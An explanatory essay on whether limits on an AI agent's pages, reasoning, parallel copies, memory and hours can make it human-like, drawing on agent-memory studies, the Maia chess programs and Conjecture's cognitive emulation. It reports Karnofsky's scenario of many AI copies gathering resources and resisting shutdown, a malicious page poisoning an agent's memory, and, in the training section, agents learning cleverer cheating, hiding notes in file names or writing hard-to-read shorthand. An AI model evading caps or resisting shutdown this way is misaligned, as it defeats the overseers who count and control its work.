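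A coordinator also has to combine the instances' results. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as coordinators on 400 tasks and found that they were consistently worse at merging their subagents' work than at dividing it. Running more subagents at once did not reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number.

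A group of agents can find it just as hard to choose among finished results as a single agent does to choose among its drafts. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) ran three agents in parallel on machine-learning problems. The best result any agent reached improved, but the result they submitted was about as good as before.

Some of these weaknesses may exist because models have had little training in teamwork. The Navier–Stokes result shows that a large group of agents can already do exceptional work when it has a strong model, a suitable problem and a proof that a computer can check.

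### Many human-level copies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a "collective superintelligence", a system of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. None of its members has to be cleverer than a person. Bostrom expected such a system to be strongest on problems with parts that its members can solve in parallel and check separately.

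Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a related argument in the 2022 essay "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined". Training an AI system takes far more computing than running one copy, so Karnofsky expected that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. For example, if training took 10<sup>30</sup> operations and each copy needed 10<sup>14</sup> a second, the computing used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. If those copies shared an aim that conflicted with people's, they could gather resources and resist being shut down, even if each was only as capable as a person.

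Anthropic makes a milder version of this argument when explaining its research system. Over the past 100,000 years, human societies have become far more capable by coordinating, while individual people have changed much less. The company similarly expects groups of agents to accomplish far more than single agents.

These arguments are relevant to caps because they already assume that each copy is limited to a human level. A rate limit set at human speed also lets each copy work day and night. A year has 8,760 hours, so a copy that never stops works as many hours as 4.4 people who each work 2,000 hours a year.

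Copies that divide independent work, such as searching millions of programs for security flaws, would need little coordination. Coordination may limit what copies add when their tasks depend on each other. Several hundred million people do not form a single mind, and the experiments suggest that agents currently waste much of their effort on such tasks. But large companies have the same problem and still achieve things that no individual could.

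Computing power is also limited. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of the Navier–Stokes result in the "millions of dollars", which few users could afford. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that the world's AI chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second in late 2025. At 41 tokens a second per agent, that is enough for 12 million to 490 million agents, if nobody used the chips for anything else. Epoch AI also thinks a shortage is likely soon, which would raise the price of the best models.

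But the capacity to run AI agents is growing quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put its growth at 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity itself. At that pace, the number of agents the world could run would double about every five and a half months.

A token limit on each instance does little to save chip capacity, because slower agents each use less of it and more of them can run at once. If every agent wrote 3.6 tokens a second instead of 41, the same chips could run about 11 times as many agents, but the chips would still limit the total number of tokens.

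### One limit for the whole account

A cap on an account removes this multiplication. If all of a user's agents share an allowance of *R* actions a minute, *n* agents get an average of *R*/*n* each, and starting another does not raise the total. Dividing the work can still help, as it did in Kim and colleagues' financial analysis.

Commercial providers can already cap the combined output of parallel instances, since rate limits like Anthropic's cover a whole customer organisation. OpenAI's agents produced 130 billion output tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, averaging about 25 million a minute. A customer held to Anthropic's lowest standard limit for Claude Fable 5.2 would need almost two and a half years to produce that many.

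Limits on customers do not apply to a company that runs its own model, as OpenAI did, or to anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers. If one person can open several accounts, they also get several times the limit, so the provider would have to identify which accounts belong to the same person.

A limit equal to one person's output would be far too strict for a company whose 500 employees all use agents. Giving each employee a limit would be closer to human output, but a manager could then direct all 500 allowances at one task. In a contest, the sensible comparison would be with an opposing team of the same size.

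The programmer Mario Zechner advises developers to let their agents write only as much code each day as the developers can review. Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, quotes Zechner's argument that a human programmer can introduce only so many mistakes in a day, while a group of agents has no such bottleneck.

Such a limit would keep a person informed about the agents' work, but it would still allow far more work than one person could produce, because reading is much faster than research. A 1,500-word railway history takes about six minutes to read at an average speed, so someone who did nothing else for eight hours could read 76 of them. Each one would take a person most of a day to research and write.

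## What do memory and trained-in knowledge add under a cap?

A cap counts an action once, however often the agent later uses what it learned. If the railway researcher learned the architect's date of death in training, or saved it last week, the agent needs no page views to find it.

An agent can hold knowledge in its weights, its context window, or a memory store. The weights are the billions of numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The context window, as Anthropic's *Context windows* defines it, is all the text the model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. A memory store is a set of files or a database that outlasts the task. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes one that appears to the agent as an ordinary folder.

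| Memory | How it is written | How it is read | Size in current systems | Nearest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | By training, before the agent starts work | Automatically, with every token | Billions of numbers | Education and practice |
| Context window | Each message, tool result and piece of reasoning adds to it | Automatically, with every token | Up to 1 million tokens in Claude models | A desk covered in open documents |
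| Memory store | The agent or a separate program saves entries | The agent opens files, or software picks entries for it | Up to 50 million tokens in one of Anthropic's stores | A notebook, or a library if many agents share it |

An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, whereas a person keeps learning on the job. The agent's trained-in knowledge therefore ends at a cut-off date. Willison gives January 2026 as the cut-off for Claude Fable 5, which came out that June.

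Anthropic compares the context window to working memory, but people can keep only a few things in mind at once. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Opus 5.5 has a window of 1 million tokens, or about 750,000 words. A person would need more than 52 hours to read that much. When the window is nearly full, the software can summarise older text to make room.

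Anthropic's memory stores hold up to 2,000 entries of about 25,000 tokens each, and an agent can use eight stores in one session. A person working full-time would need more than a year to read one full store. People also have libraries, but they search them more slowly.

### Learning once, using many times

Suppose an agent has to work with an unfamiliar accounting system. Learning how the system works takes *L* = 200 actions, and each task then takes *t* = 10. If the agent keeps what it learned, the average over *n* tasks is:

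average = *t* + *L*/*n*

Over 50 tasks, this averages 10 + 200/50 = 14 actions per task. An agent that forgets everything relearns the system each time and needs 210. If reading the saved notes takes two actions per task, the average rises only to about 16.

Memory can also let an agent get around a budget that applies to each task separately. With 30 actions per task, an agent that forgets between tasks never finishes any of them. An agent with memory uses its first six budgets to learn. On the seventh task it uses 20 actions to finish learning and 10 to do the work, and it can complete every task after that.

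Other instances can use the same notes, since several agents can work with one store at the same time, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. If 100 instances each do 50 tasks, a single instance's 200 learning actions serve all 5,000 tasks, and the average falls to 10.04 actions per task. A company can give 100 employees the same manual, but each has to read and practise it.

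### Experiments with and without memory

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave agents a memory that started empty. After each task, a language model judged whether the agent had succeeded and wrote down general lessons. Before the next task, the software added the most relevant lessons to the agent's instructions. The judge was right only 73% of the time on one set of shopping tasks, but simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% gave similar results. On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised the agent's success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%.

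In *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents*, Bi, Hu and Nasir (2025) saved individual actions instead of lessons. Each entry recorded how the web page looked, the agent's goal, the action it took and the result. The agent then received entries from similar pages. All three work for Altrina, which makes the agent.

In *Grounding Agent Memory*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 a series of 40 questions about a database whose structure it had to discover. After each answer, a second agent, the curator, saw the grade and decided what to save. In the best version, the curator could also query the database to check a note before saving it.

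| Experiment | Success without memory | Success with memory | Actions without memory | Actions with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues: websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 9.7 steps | 8.3 steps |
| Ouyang and colleagues: software repair, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% | 30.3 steps | 27.5 steps |
| Bi and colleagues: websites, average of five models | 40.3% | 44.1% | 25.2 steps | 20.2 steps |
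| Suresh and colleagues: database questions, GPT-5.4 | 39% | 73% | 8.8 queries | 4.7 queries |

Memory raised the success rate and reduced the number of actions in every row, but the savings are far below the 93% in the accounting example. They are largest for the database, where every question concerned the same system. The website tasks have less in common, and a model that has read about thousands of online shops has less to learn about a new one.

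The database figures also somewhat overstate the benefit of memory, because Suresh and colleagues did not count calls that read or maintained the store. In Anthropic's system, an agent reads its notes with ordinary tool calls, so a cap on all tool calls would count those reads. The cap would also have to cover the curator's work, or a developer could get around it by moving the exploration to a second agent.

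Saved programs can shorten a task much more than written notes. In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) had an agent turn its successful runs into small programs, such as one that searches a shop for a product. The agent tested each program before adding it to its library. On a task to change a customer's billing and shipping addresses, an agent without a library used all 50 allowed steps and failed. An agent with written notes took 27 steps, and one with saved programs took four.

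That was a favourable case. Across 812 shorter tasks, saved programs reduced the average from 5.6 steps to 5.0 and raised the success rate from 32.7% to 40.4%. A saved program still has to click and type, so it would save less under a cap on those operations than under a cap on steps.

### Fewer steps, more tokens

Whether memory helps an agent under a cap depends on what the cap counts. *REM* (2026) tested coding agents on 99 tasks. Giving the agent a full transcript of earlier work shortened its runs from 70 turns to 50 but raised its cost-weighted token use from 452,000 to 768,000 per task. The transcript would therefore help an agent under a cap on turns but hurt one under a cap on tokens.

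REM's own method stores a more compact document and retrieves parts of it. This cut token use to 374,000 and saved six turns. The agent solved 27.6% of the tasks, compared with 24.9% without memory, but this difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Li, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CoReMem*, found that none of the four existing kinds of memory they tried, including ReasoningBank, reduced both steps and total tokens on a series of coding tasks. Running each one used more tokens than it saved. To see what was worth keeping, they gave an agent the full record of the previous task and removed one part at a time. Removing either the commands or the code the earlier agent had read made the next task take more steps. Removing the earlier agent's reasoning added no steps and saved tokens.

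A memory built from file locations and test commands gave the same typical reduction in steps as the full record, at 6% of its size. Li and colleagues then trained a model with 27 billion parameters to use such notes. It solved 25.7% of the tasks, compared with 21.0% for the untrained model without notes, and used 17% fewer steps and 11% fewer tokens. Some of the improvement may come from the training itself.

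Stronger models seem to benefit more from a memory store. When Anthropic had two models play the card game Slay the Spire, saved notes improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's.

### Missed, outdated and ignored memories

If the accounting agent's notes fail on one task in ten and it has to relearn the system each time, its average rises from 14 actions per task to about 34. A memory store's reliability therefore matters as much as its size.

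*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested agents' reliability in simulated customer service, computer operations and personal assistance. In one session, a user gave the agent a fact, such as an agreed refund, and the agent had to act on it in a later session. In the hardest tasks, the user changed the fact in between.

Some stores returned the entries closest in meaning to the current request. The old and new values both matched, so success on the changed facts ranged from 30% to 95%, depending on the model and the kind of work. Stores that replaced the old value, or rewrote a summary after every session, scored between 70% and 100%. In customer service, Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model in the study, scored 75% with retrieval and 100% with the other two kinds of store.

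A memory store can also fail to record a fact. When Mishra and Mishra used a language model instead of hand-written rules to extract facts, success on computer-operations tasks that needed several facts fell from 100% to 40%.

Agents sometimes find the right entry but don't act on it. In the hardest tasks with a retrieval store, GPT-4.1 mini retrieved the correct new value 55 times but acted on it only 30 times. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes stated the correct refund and then refused to pay it, because the only evidence of the agreement was its own earlier messages. These refusals lowered its score, though a careful employee might also have refused.

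Other tests found similar problems. *STALE* (2026) used 400 scenarios in which new information made an old memory invalid, and found that a model could recognise that the memory was invalid and still not apply the update. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes agents that rely on an old note, such as a user's former airline, even when the current text contains the right answer. Leading memory methods had low success rates on the longer series of connected tasks in *MemoryArena* (2026).

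Keeping everything in the context window avoids retrieval, but Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills. When Suresh and colleagues gave their agent all its earlier transcripts, it needed 3.0 queries per question, the fewest of any version. But it passed 61% of the questions, compared with 73% for the best store, and read more than three times as many tokens. The pass rates varied enough between runs to make the 12-point gap uncertain.

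Saved procedures can mislead an agent in another way. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, notes that a procedure usually leaves out the evidence that justified it, so an agent may keep a shortcut that worked in one test as a general rule. When Wang and colleagues moved their agent from a practice shop to Target's real website, its search program still worked but its sorting program did not, because Target's page opens a side panel instead of a menu. The agent usually noticed such mismatches and avoided the program.

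Sharing a memory store spreads its mistakes along with its benefits. Anthropic warns that a malicious web page could trick an agent into saving harmful instructions that agents in later sessions would trust.

### Experience from before the cap

An agent usually gets most of its experience before it starts a task. AlphaStar's agents had up to 200 years of practice games, and some of that practice carried over to unfamiliar maps. When DeepMind accidentally ran the agents on maps other than the one used for the December 2018 matches, they still played well, though not as well as in the matches.

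Language models have a similar advantage in reading. Someone reading for eight hours every day for 70 years, at 238 words a minute, would read about 2.9 billion words, or 3.9 billion tokens. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, and each trillion equals about 250 such lifetimes of reading, though models do not retain everything they are trained on.

In the accounting example, an agent that learned the system in training can skip the 200 actions needed to learn it and complete its first task in 10. This helps explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro could reach half its web-research score without any tools, and why GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from searching for facts about well-known things.

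A model also has to decide when to rely on what it knows. Anthropic tells users that Claude makes this choice on every turn and is more likely to answer directly at lower effort settings. A strict cap on searches also pushes an agent to answer directly. This saves actions when the agent's knowledge is right, but produces outdated answers when the facts have changed since training.

Developers can also give an agent other people's experience as "skills", written procedures that it reads before a task. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested them on 87 tasks. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills, carefully selected ones raised the average success rate in that test from 24.3% to 40.6%, while skills the models wrote themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) found gains of 4.6 to 19.5 points across nine combinations of model and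 software, but some procedures only added work to tasks the agent could already do.

People also bring education and manuals to their work, and a lawyer's years at university don't count against the time allowed for a case. A language-model agent differs in how much it brings, and a limit that starts when the agent starts work cannot reduce that amount.

### Wiping memory between tasks

A developer could erase an agent's memory after every task. This is easy, since Anthropic's managed agents already start each session with an empty context unless the developer attaches a memory store. In the accounting example, erasing memory raises the average from 14 actions to 210, and under a budget of 30 actions the agent never completes a task.

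The experiments suggest that the effect of wiping an agent's memory depends on how closely its tasks are connected. Without memory, the agents in Mishra and Mishra's study succeeded on at most 5% of the tasks that required a changed fact from an earlier session. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored zero on the ones they tried, so a stronger model could not make up for the missing fact. But on tasks that contained everything the agent needed, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 83% to 100% of the time without any memory, so wiping would not limit an agent on such tasks.

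Wiping the store also leaves the results of earlier work in place. In Li and colleagues' coding tasks, each agent inherited the files that the previous one had changed, even when it received no notes. Those files can contain tests, comments and finished tools, and an agent could keep notes in them. In Mishra and Mishra's early tests, some agents paid refunds before the user wanted them to, so a later session found the job already done. To remove such traces, a developer would have to undo the work.

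The rule depends on where one task ends and the next begins. The railway question used about 8,400 tokens, so more than 100 similar questions would fit into one window of 1 million tokens. If a user submits them as a single task, the agent can keep everything it finds. Users can also export a store before the wipe and load its contents into a new one.

Wiping an agent's memory makes it less human-like, because people normally remember things from one day to the next. An assistant who forgets a customer's address overnight is less like a person than one who writes it down. Wiping also leaves everything the model learned in training in its weights, and a developer can add the erased experience to the next version's weights by training it on records of old runs.

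## Could a wider set of limits make an agent human-like?

A cap on one resource leaves an agent free to use more of another. The railway researcher can make up for its 30-page limit with longer reasoning, extra instances or notes from last week. A developer could try to prevent this by limiting pages, writing, reasoning, instances, memory and hours together, and by counting all the agents' use toward one total for the person who started them.

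### One day's work for one user

The earlier caps for the railway history allowed 30 pages, 3,000 typed words and eight hours, with no limit on private reasoning. A person who read and typed that much at average speeds would have about 2 hours and 20 minutes left. At speaking pace, that is enough for about 22,000 words of reasoning, or 30,000 tokens.

The developer does not have to fix each number separately. The whole day can be one allowance of time, with each activity charged at a human speed:

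(words read ÷ 238) + (words typed ÷ 52) + (words of reasoning ÷ 160) ≤ 480 minutes

Under the formula, an agent that opens only 10 pages has time for about 70,000 tokens of reasoning. People make the same trade when they read less and think more. The formula is strict because it doesn't count the thinking people do while they read, but generous because it leaves no time for breaks.

The same allowance can also limit memory. A note uses typing time when the agent saves it and reading time whenever the agent reopens it, so a 2,000-word notebook takes 38 minutes to write and 8 minutes to reread. The agent can keep its notes overnight, as a person would, so this rule is more human-like than wiping them. The software would also remove each page from the context window once the agent has taken notes on it, because people don't remember 67,500 words exactly.

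| Limit | Setting for the railway history | Advantage it removes | Cost in usefulness | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outward operations | 30 pages opened, 3,000 words typed, one report submitted | Reading hundreds of sources or submitting many versions | The agent may miss a source it would have found on page 31 | Software between the agent and the web counts pages and words, including those that programs handle |
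| Reasoning | About 30,000 tokens if the agent opens all 30 pages | Writing 700 drafts, since there is room for at most 15 | Less checking, and probably more mistakes | The model's provider counts tokens and separately limits any computation that produces no text |
| Instances | One, or several that share the allowance | Ten copies reading 300 pages | Histories of 100 stations take 100 working days | The provider links every account and agent to one person |
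| Stored memory | Only notes typed within the allowance | Exact recall of every page, and notes from other people's agents | The agent has to reopen a page to check a quotation | Software charges for saving and rereading each note |
| Hours | Eight a day, with each activity taking as long as it would take a person | Finishing in minutes or working all night | The user waits a day for the report | A clock outside the agent |

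The limit on hours also has to hold the agent to a human pace. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second would finish its reasoning and typing in about 11 minutes, so the eight-hour limit would make no difference.

The responsible user is the hardest thing to determine. The count has to include subagents, programs that summarise pages and any separate agent that maintains the notes. Even then, it would miss work done on another company's computers, such as when a search engine summarises its results with its own AI. A developer could reasonably ignore this work, because a human researcher would use the same search engine.

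These limits remove much of what makes an agent useful. Canaan and colleagues note that a high rate of actions may seem unfair in a game but be extremely desirable for solving a real problem. A user who accepts every limit in the table gets roughly the output of one hired researcher, probably at a lower price.

The table has no row for what the model learned in training. The developer could choose a model that knows less, but that would replace the system instead of limiting it.

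### Why complete fairness needs a human being

Canaan and colleagues argue that no list of limits can make a contest completely fair, partly because some resources have no common unit for people and machines. An organiser could compare computing power by electricity, storage, the number of neurons or the number of positions searched. But a brain also runs a body, so it is hard to say how much of its energy goes into the game, and harder still to count the energy a player spent on learning beforehand. Making an agent take as long to reason as a person would take to say the same words requires a similar guess.

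Banning a machine's advantages one by one also has no natural stopping point. An organiser might ban a database of openings, arguing that the program is only looking up moves, and then ban search, arguing that it is only calculating. The same complaint applies to everything else a computer does, so no program could show that it had mastered a game. Canaan and colleagues compare this reasoning to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without understanding the language.

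Giving people the machine's aids becomes absurd in a different way. A player with notes and spare boards is still playing chess, but if the organiser keeps adding aids, the human side eventually has a program that chooses every move, and the match is between two copies of the same program.

Limits work best on physical abilities. For a proposed soccer match between robots and people, Peter Stone and colleagues suggested that robots should not run much faster than humans and should communicate only through sounds people can hear. Emotions are much harder to match. A designer could add random errors at stressful moments, but Canaan and colleagues object that this would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player.

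They conclude that a completely fair opponent would have to be essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human with a full history of human-like experiences. The joint limits cover one working day, so they cannot supply that history.

### Training under the limits

Another problem is that developers train agents to get good results, and an agent that trains under a set of limits learns to get the most out of whatever they leave free. A simple model shows how this works. Suppose the quality of the railway history, *Q*, depends on the number of pages *P* and the amount of reasoning *R*:

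*Q* = *A* × *P*<sup>*α*</sup> × *R*<sup>*β*</sup>

*α* and *β* describe how much pages and reasoning matter. *A* stands for the agent's skill, such as choosing good sources and noticing when they disagree.

If the developer caps only pages, the agent can compensate with more reasoning. If *P* is halved, the agent needs 2<sup>*α*/*β*</sup> times as much reasoning to reach the same quality, or four times as much if pages matter twice as much as reasoning. In practice, the agent can compensate less than the model predicts, because reasoning cannot supply missing facts.

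Capping pages and reasoning together prevents this trade but does not limit *A*. Training under the caps can keep raising the agent's skill, with nothing to hold it at a human level. A limit can also make behaviour less human-like, as with the simulated spacecraft pilots that corrected a tilt even faster when trained with delays.

An agent under the joint limits would have good reason to write its reasoning in a dense shorthand, as GPT-6 Astra did in its notes on the puzzle games. If one token of shorthand replaces several English words, 30,000 tokens are equivalent to far more than 2 hours and 20 minutes of speech. People would also find the reasoning harder to follow.

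Training can reward evasion as well as skill. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) introduces lectures by Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. Christiano thinks that current training produces models that aim for high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If every saved note uses up part of a railway researcher's budget, the agent might hide information in file names or search queries instead. If the developer penalises the obvious tricks, training may favour ones that are harder to spot.

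Christiano's warning is about cheating in general, so we can't use it to estimate how often capped agents would cheat. Enforcing the limits from outside the agent makes cheating harder, because the agent then has to find something the counter doesn't record. But each new limit adds a definition, such as what counts as a note or a page, and each definition may have gaps.

### Close enough for what?

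A defender of the joint limits can reply that the limits only need to be good enough for their purpose. Canaan and colleagues accept some of this argument. They think imperfect contests still have value, partly because researchers often follow a famous result with a version that depends less on fast reactions or human expertise.

The limits may be enough to make a contest fair. In a local history prize open to both people and agents, for example, the joint limits would give everyone about the same amount of time to read, write and deliberate. The agents would still know more before they start, but organisers who count wide reading as part of an entrant's ability could call the contest fair. Those who think reading trillions of words is a different kind of advantage would not consider it fair under any limit on the day's work.

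The limits do much less to make an agent behave like a human. They do not make it lose concentration after lunch, trust a favourite archive too much or follow an interesting story that has nothing to do with the railway. In the spacecraft experiment, physical limits closed just over half of the gap between the unconstrained agents and ordinary human variation, and speed and delay matter far more in that task than in writing history.

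The limits cap the quantity of an agent's work more effectively than its quality. The user gets one history a day however good the model is, but that history may be better than anything a person could write in the same time. Similarly, the limits would stop a fraudster from sending thousands of personal emails a day, but not from sending one exceptionally persuasive email.

### Training a program to make human moves

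A designer who wants human-like behaviour can train for it directly, and researchers have taken this furthest in chess. Most chess programs look for the best move, but one called Maia predicts the move that a person with a given rating would play. It learned to do this from records of online games.

The original Maia consisted of nine neural networks, each trained on games by players in a different rating range between 1100 and 1900. Researchers judge such programs by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the program predicts the move the person played. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, the 2020 paper on Maia, reports accuracies from 46% to just over 52%. The lowest came from using the network for 1900-rated players to predict the moves of 1100-rated players. None of the versions of Stockfish and Leela in the comparison, both strong chess programs, exceeded 46%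 at any skill level. Adding a search through future moves, which makes a chess program stronger, made Maia worse at predicting people's moves.

Later programs improved on this. *Maia-2* (2024) presents a single network for all skill levels, trained on 169 million games. Allie, the program in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), also models how long people think and when they resign. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces Maia-3 and compares the programs on 884,049 positions from fast online games.

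| Program | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

A score of 57.1% is better than it may look, because people with the same rating often choose different moves. If 60% of them would play a certain move, even a perfect predictor is right only 60% of the time. Let *p*(*a*|*s*) be the share of players who would choose move *a* in position *s*. The highest possible accuracy is then the average, over all positions, of the most popular move's share:

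E<sub>*s*</sub>[max<sub>*a*</sub> *p*(*a*|*s*)]

The test skips the first 10 moves, which a program can easily memorise, and all moves after a player's clock first falls below 30 seconds, when play becomes more erratic. It therefore does not show whether Maia-3 plays like a person when short of time.

Maia-3 treats the level of play as a setting. During training, it learns one list of 128 numbers for a rating of 0, *e*<sub>weak</sub>, and another for a rating of 5000, *e*<sub>strong</sub>. For a player rated *k*, it mixes them:

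*e<sub>k</sub>* = *γe*<sub>weak</sub> + (1 − *γ*)*e*<sub>strong</sub>, where *γ* = (5000 − *k*)/5000

For a rating of 1500, the mixture is 70% weak and 30% strong. The rest of the network stays the same when the rating changes (*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, 2026).

An action cap does not teach an agent which mistakes people make. Similarly, letting a chess program examine fewer positions weakens it but does not teach it which mistakes a 1500-rated player makes. Maia-3 learns those mistakes from human games. It also chooses each move in a single pass through its network, so extra thinking time does not make it stronger.

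One weakness of the method is that it imitates groups of players instead of individuals. *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia and its successors as models of the population at a given skill level. An early attempt to fit Maia to individual players raised its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but needed at least 5,000 games from each player. A later method needed only about 20 games per player.

A program that always plays the crowd's most common move can also play better than the crowd. Suppose 40% of players find the right move in a position, and 20% make each of three different mistakes. The program would play the right move every time. Picking moves at random in those proportions would bring back the mistakes, but consecutive moves might then belong to different players' plans.

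Human-move prediction also needs an enormous amount of data about people doing the same task. The games used to train Maia-2 contain 9.1 billion positions, and in each the player chose from a short list of legal moves. Similar data would be very hard to collect for historical research, where a person's next step might be to reread a paragraph, phone an archivist or give up on a lead.

The network's design doesn't keep it at a human level, either. Monroe and colleagues trained the same kind of network on games that Leela had played against itself. The new network made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger, and Leela later beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The human-likeness comes from the training data and the goal of predicting people, and it can fade if a developer later trains the program to win. DeepMind had to penalize AlphaStar for departing from the human play it had learned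 from.

### Building AI that reasons like a person

A program can make the same move as a person for entirely different reasons. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the London AI safety company Conjecture, proposed systems that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

Conjecture planned to reproduce the steps of human thought rather than simulate the brain's neurons. It wanted to use as little "Magic" as possible, meaning computation that works without anyone knowing why, which includes most of modern machine learning. Developers would track where they used it so that they could predict what the system could do. The system would stay within the range of human abilities, which existing laws and institutions assume, and would tend to fail as people do. Conjecture also proposed a test, that these systems should be able to replace the people in any safety plan without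 greatly changing how the plan works.

Five months later, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) described the design more clearly. Developers would build the system from components with specific purposes, use language models sparingly and show the reasoning in language that users could read and edit. The plan ruled out autonomous agents, swarms of agents and unlimited increases in scale. For the railway history, one component might compare sources and record why it preferred one date to another. A cap on reasoning tokens limits how much an agent thinks but does not make its thinking understandable in this way.

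Conjecture admitted that this would be a slower way to build advanced AI and that it would not stop malicious users. It also pointed out that the chess program AlphaZero is much stronger than Deep Blue and in some ways simpler, although Deep Blue needed far more specialised human work. This example counts against the plan's chances in a competitive industry.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised further objections to *Cognitive Emulation*. One thought the proposal, which gave few technical details, sounded like a wish rather than a research agenda. Another thought Conjecture had started years too late to catch up with other developers. A third pointed out that many copies of a system with a human-like mind, all running very fast, could together do thousands of years of thinking. If so, cognitive emulation would also need limits on speed and the number of copies.

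The project did not change how the leading companies build AI. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) presented Conjecture's plans under the new name of "cognitive software". In March 2026, Connor Leahy, who had led Conjecture since its founding, announced that the company was winding down and joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. By then, the leading companies were selling the kind of autonomous agents Conjecture had wanted to avoid.

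### Time to look

A cap limits how much an agent can do before a person has a chance to look, even if it does not make the agent human-like. Suppose an agent is giving the 500 files the wrong names and the user notices after ten minutes. If the agent can rename one file a minute and save up only one permit, at most 11 files have the wrong name. Without a cap, the agent could have renamed all 500 in seconds. This protection works regardless of how the agent reasons or how skilled it is, provided that the cap counts the right operations and someone checks the work. If the railway researcher's 30 pages are spread over eight hours, the agent opens one every 16 minutes, which gives the user time to read each page in full before the next.
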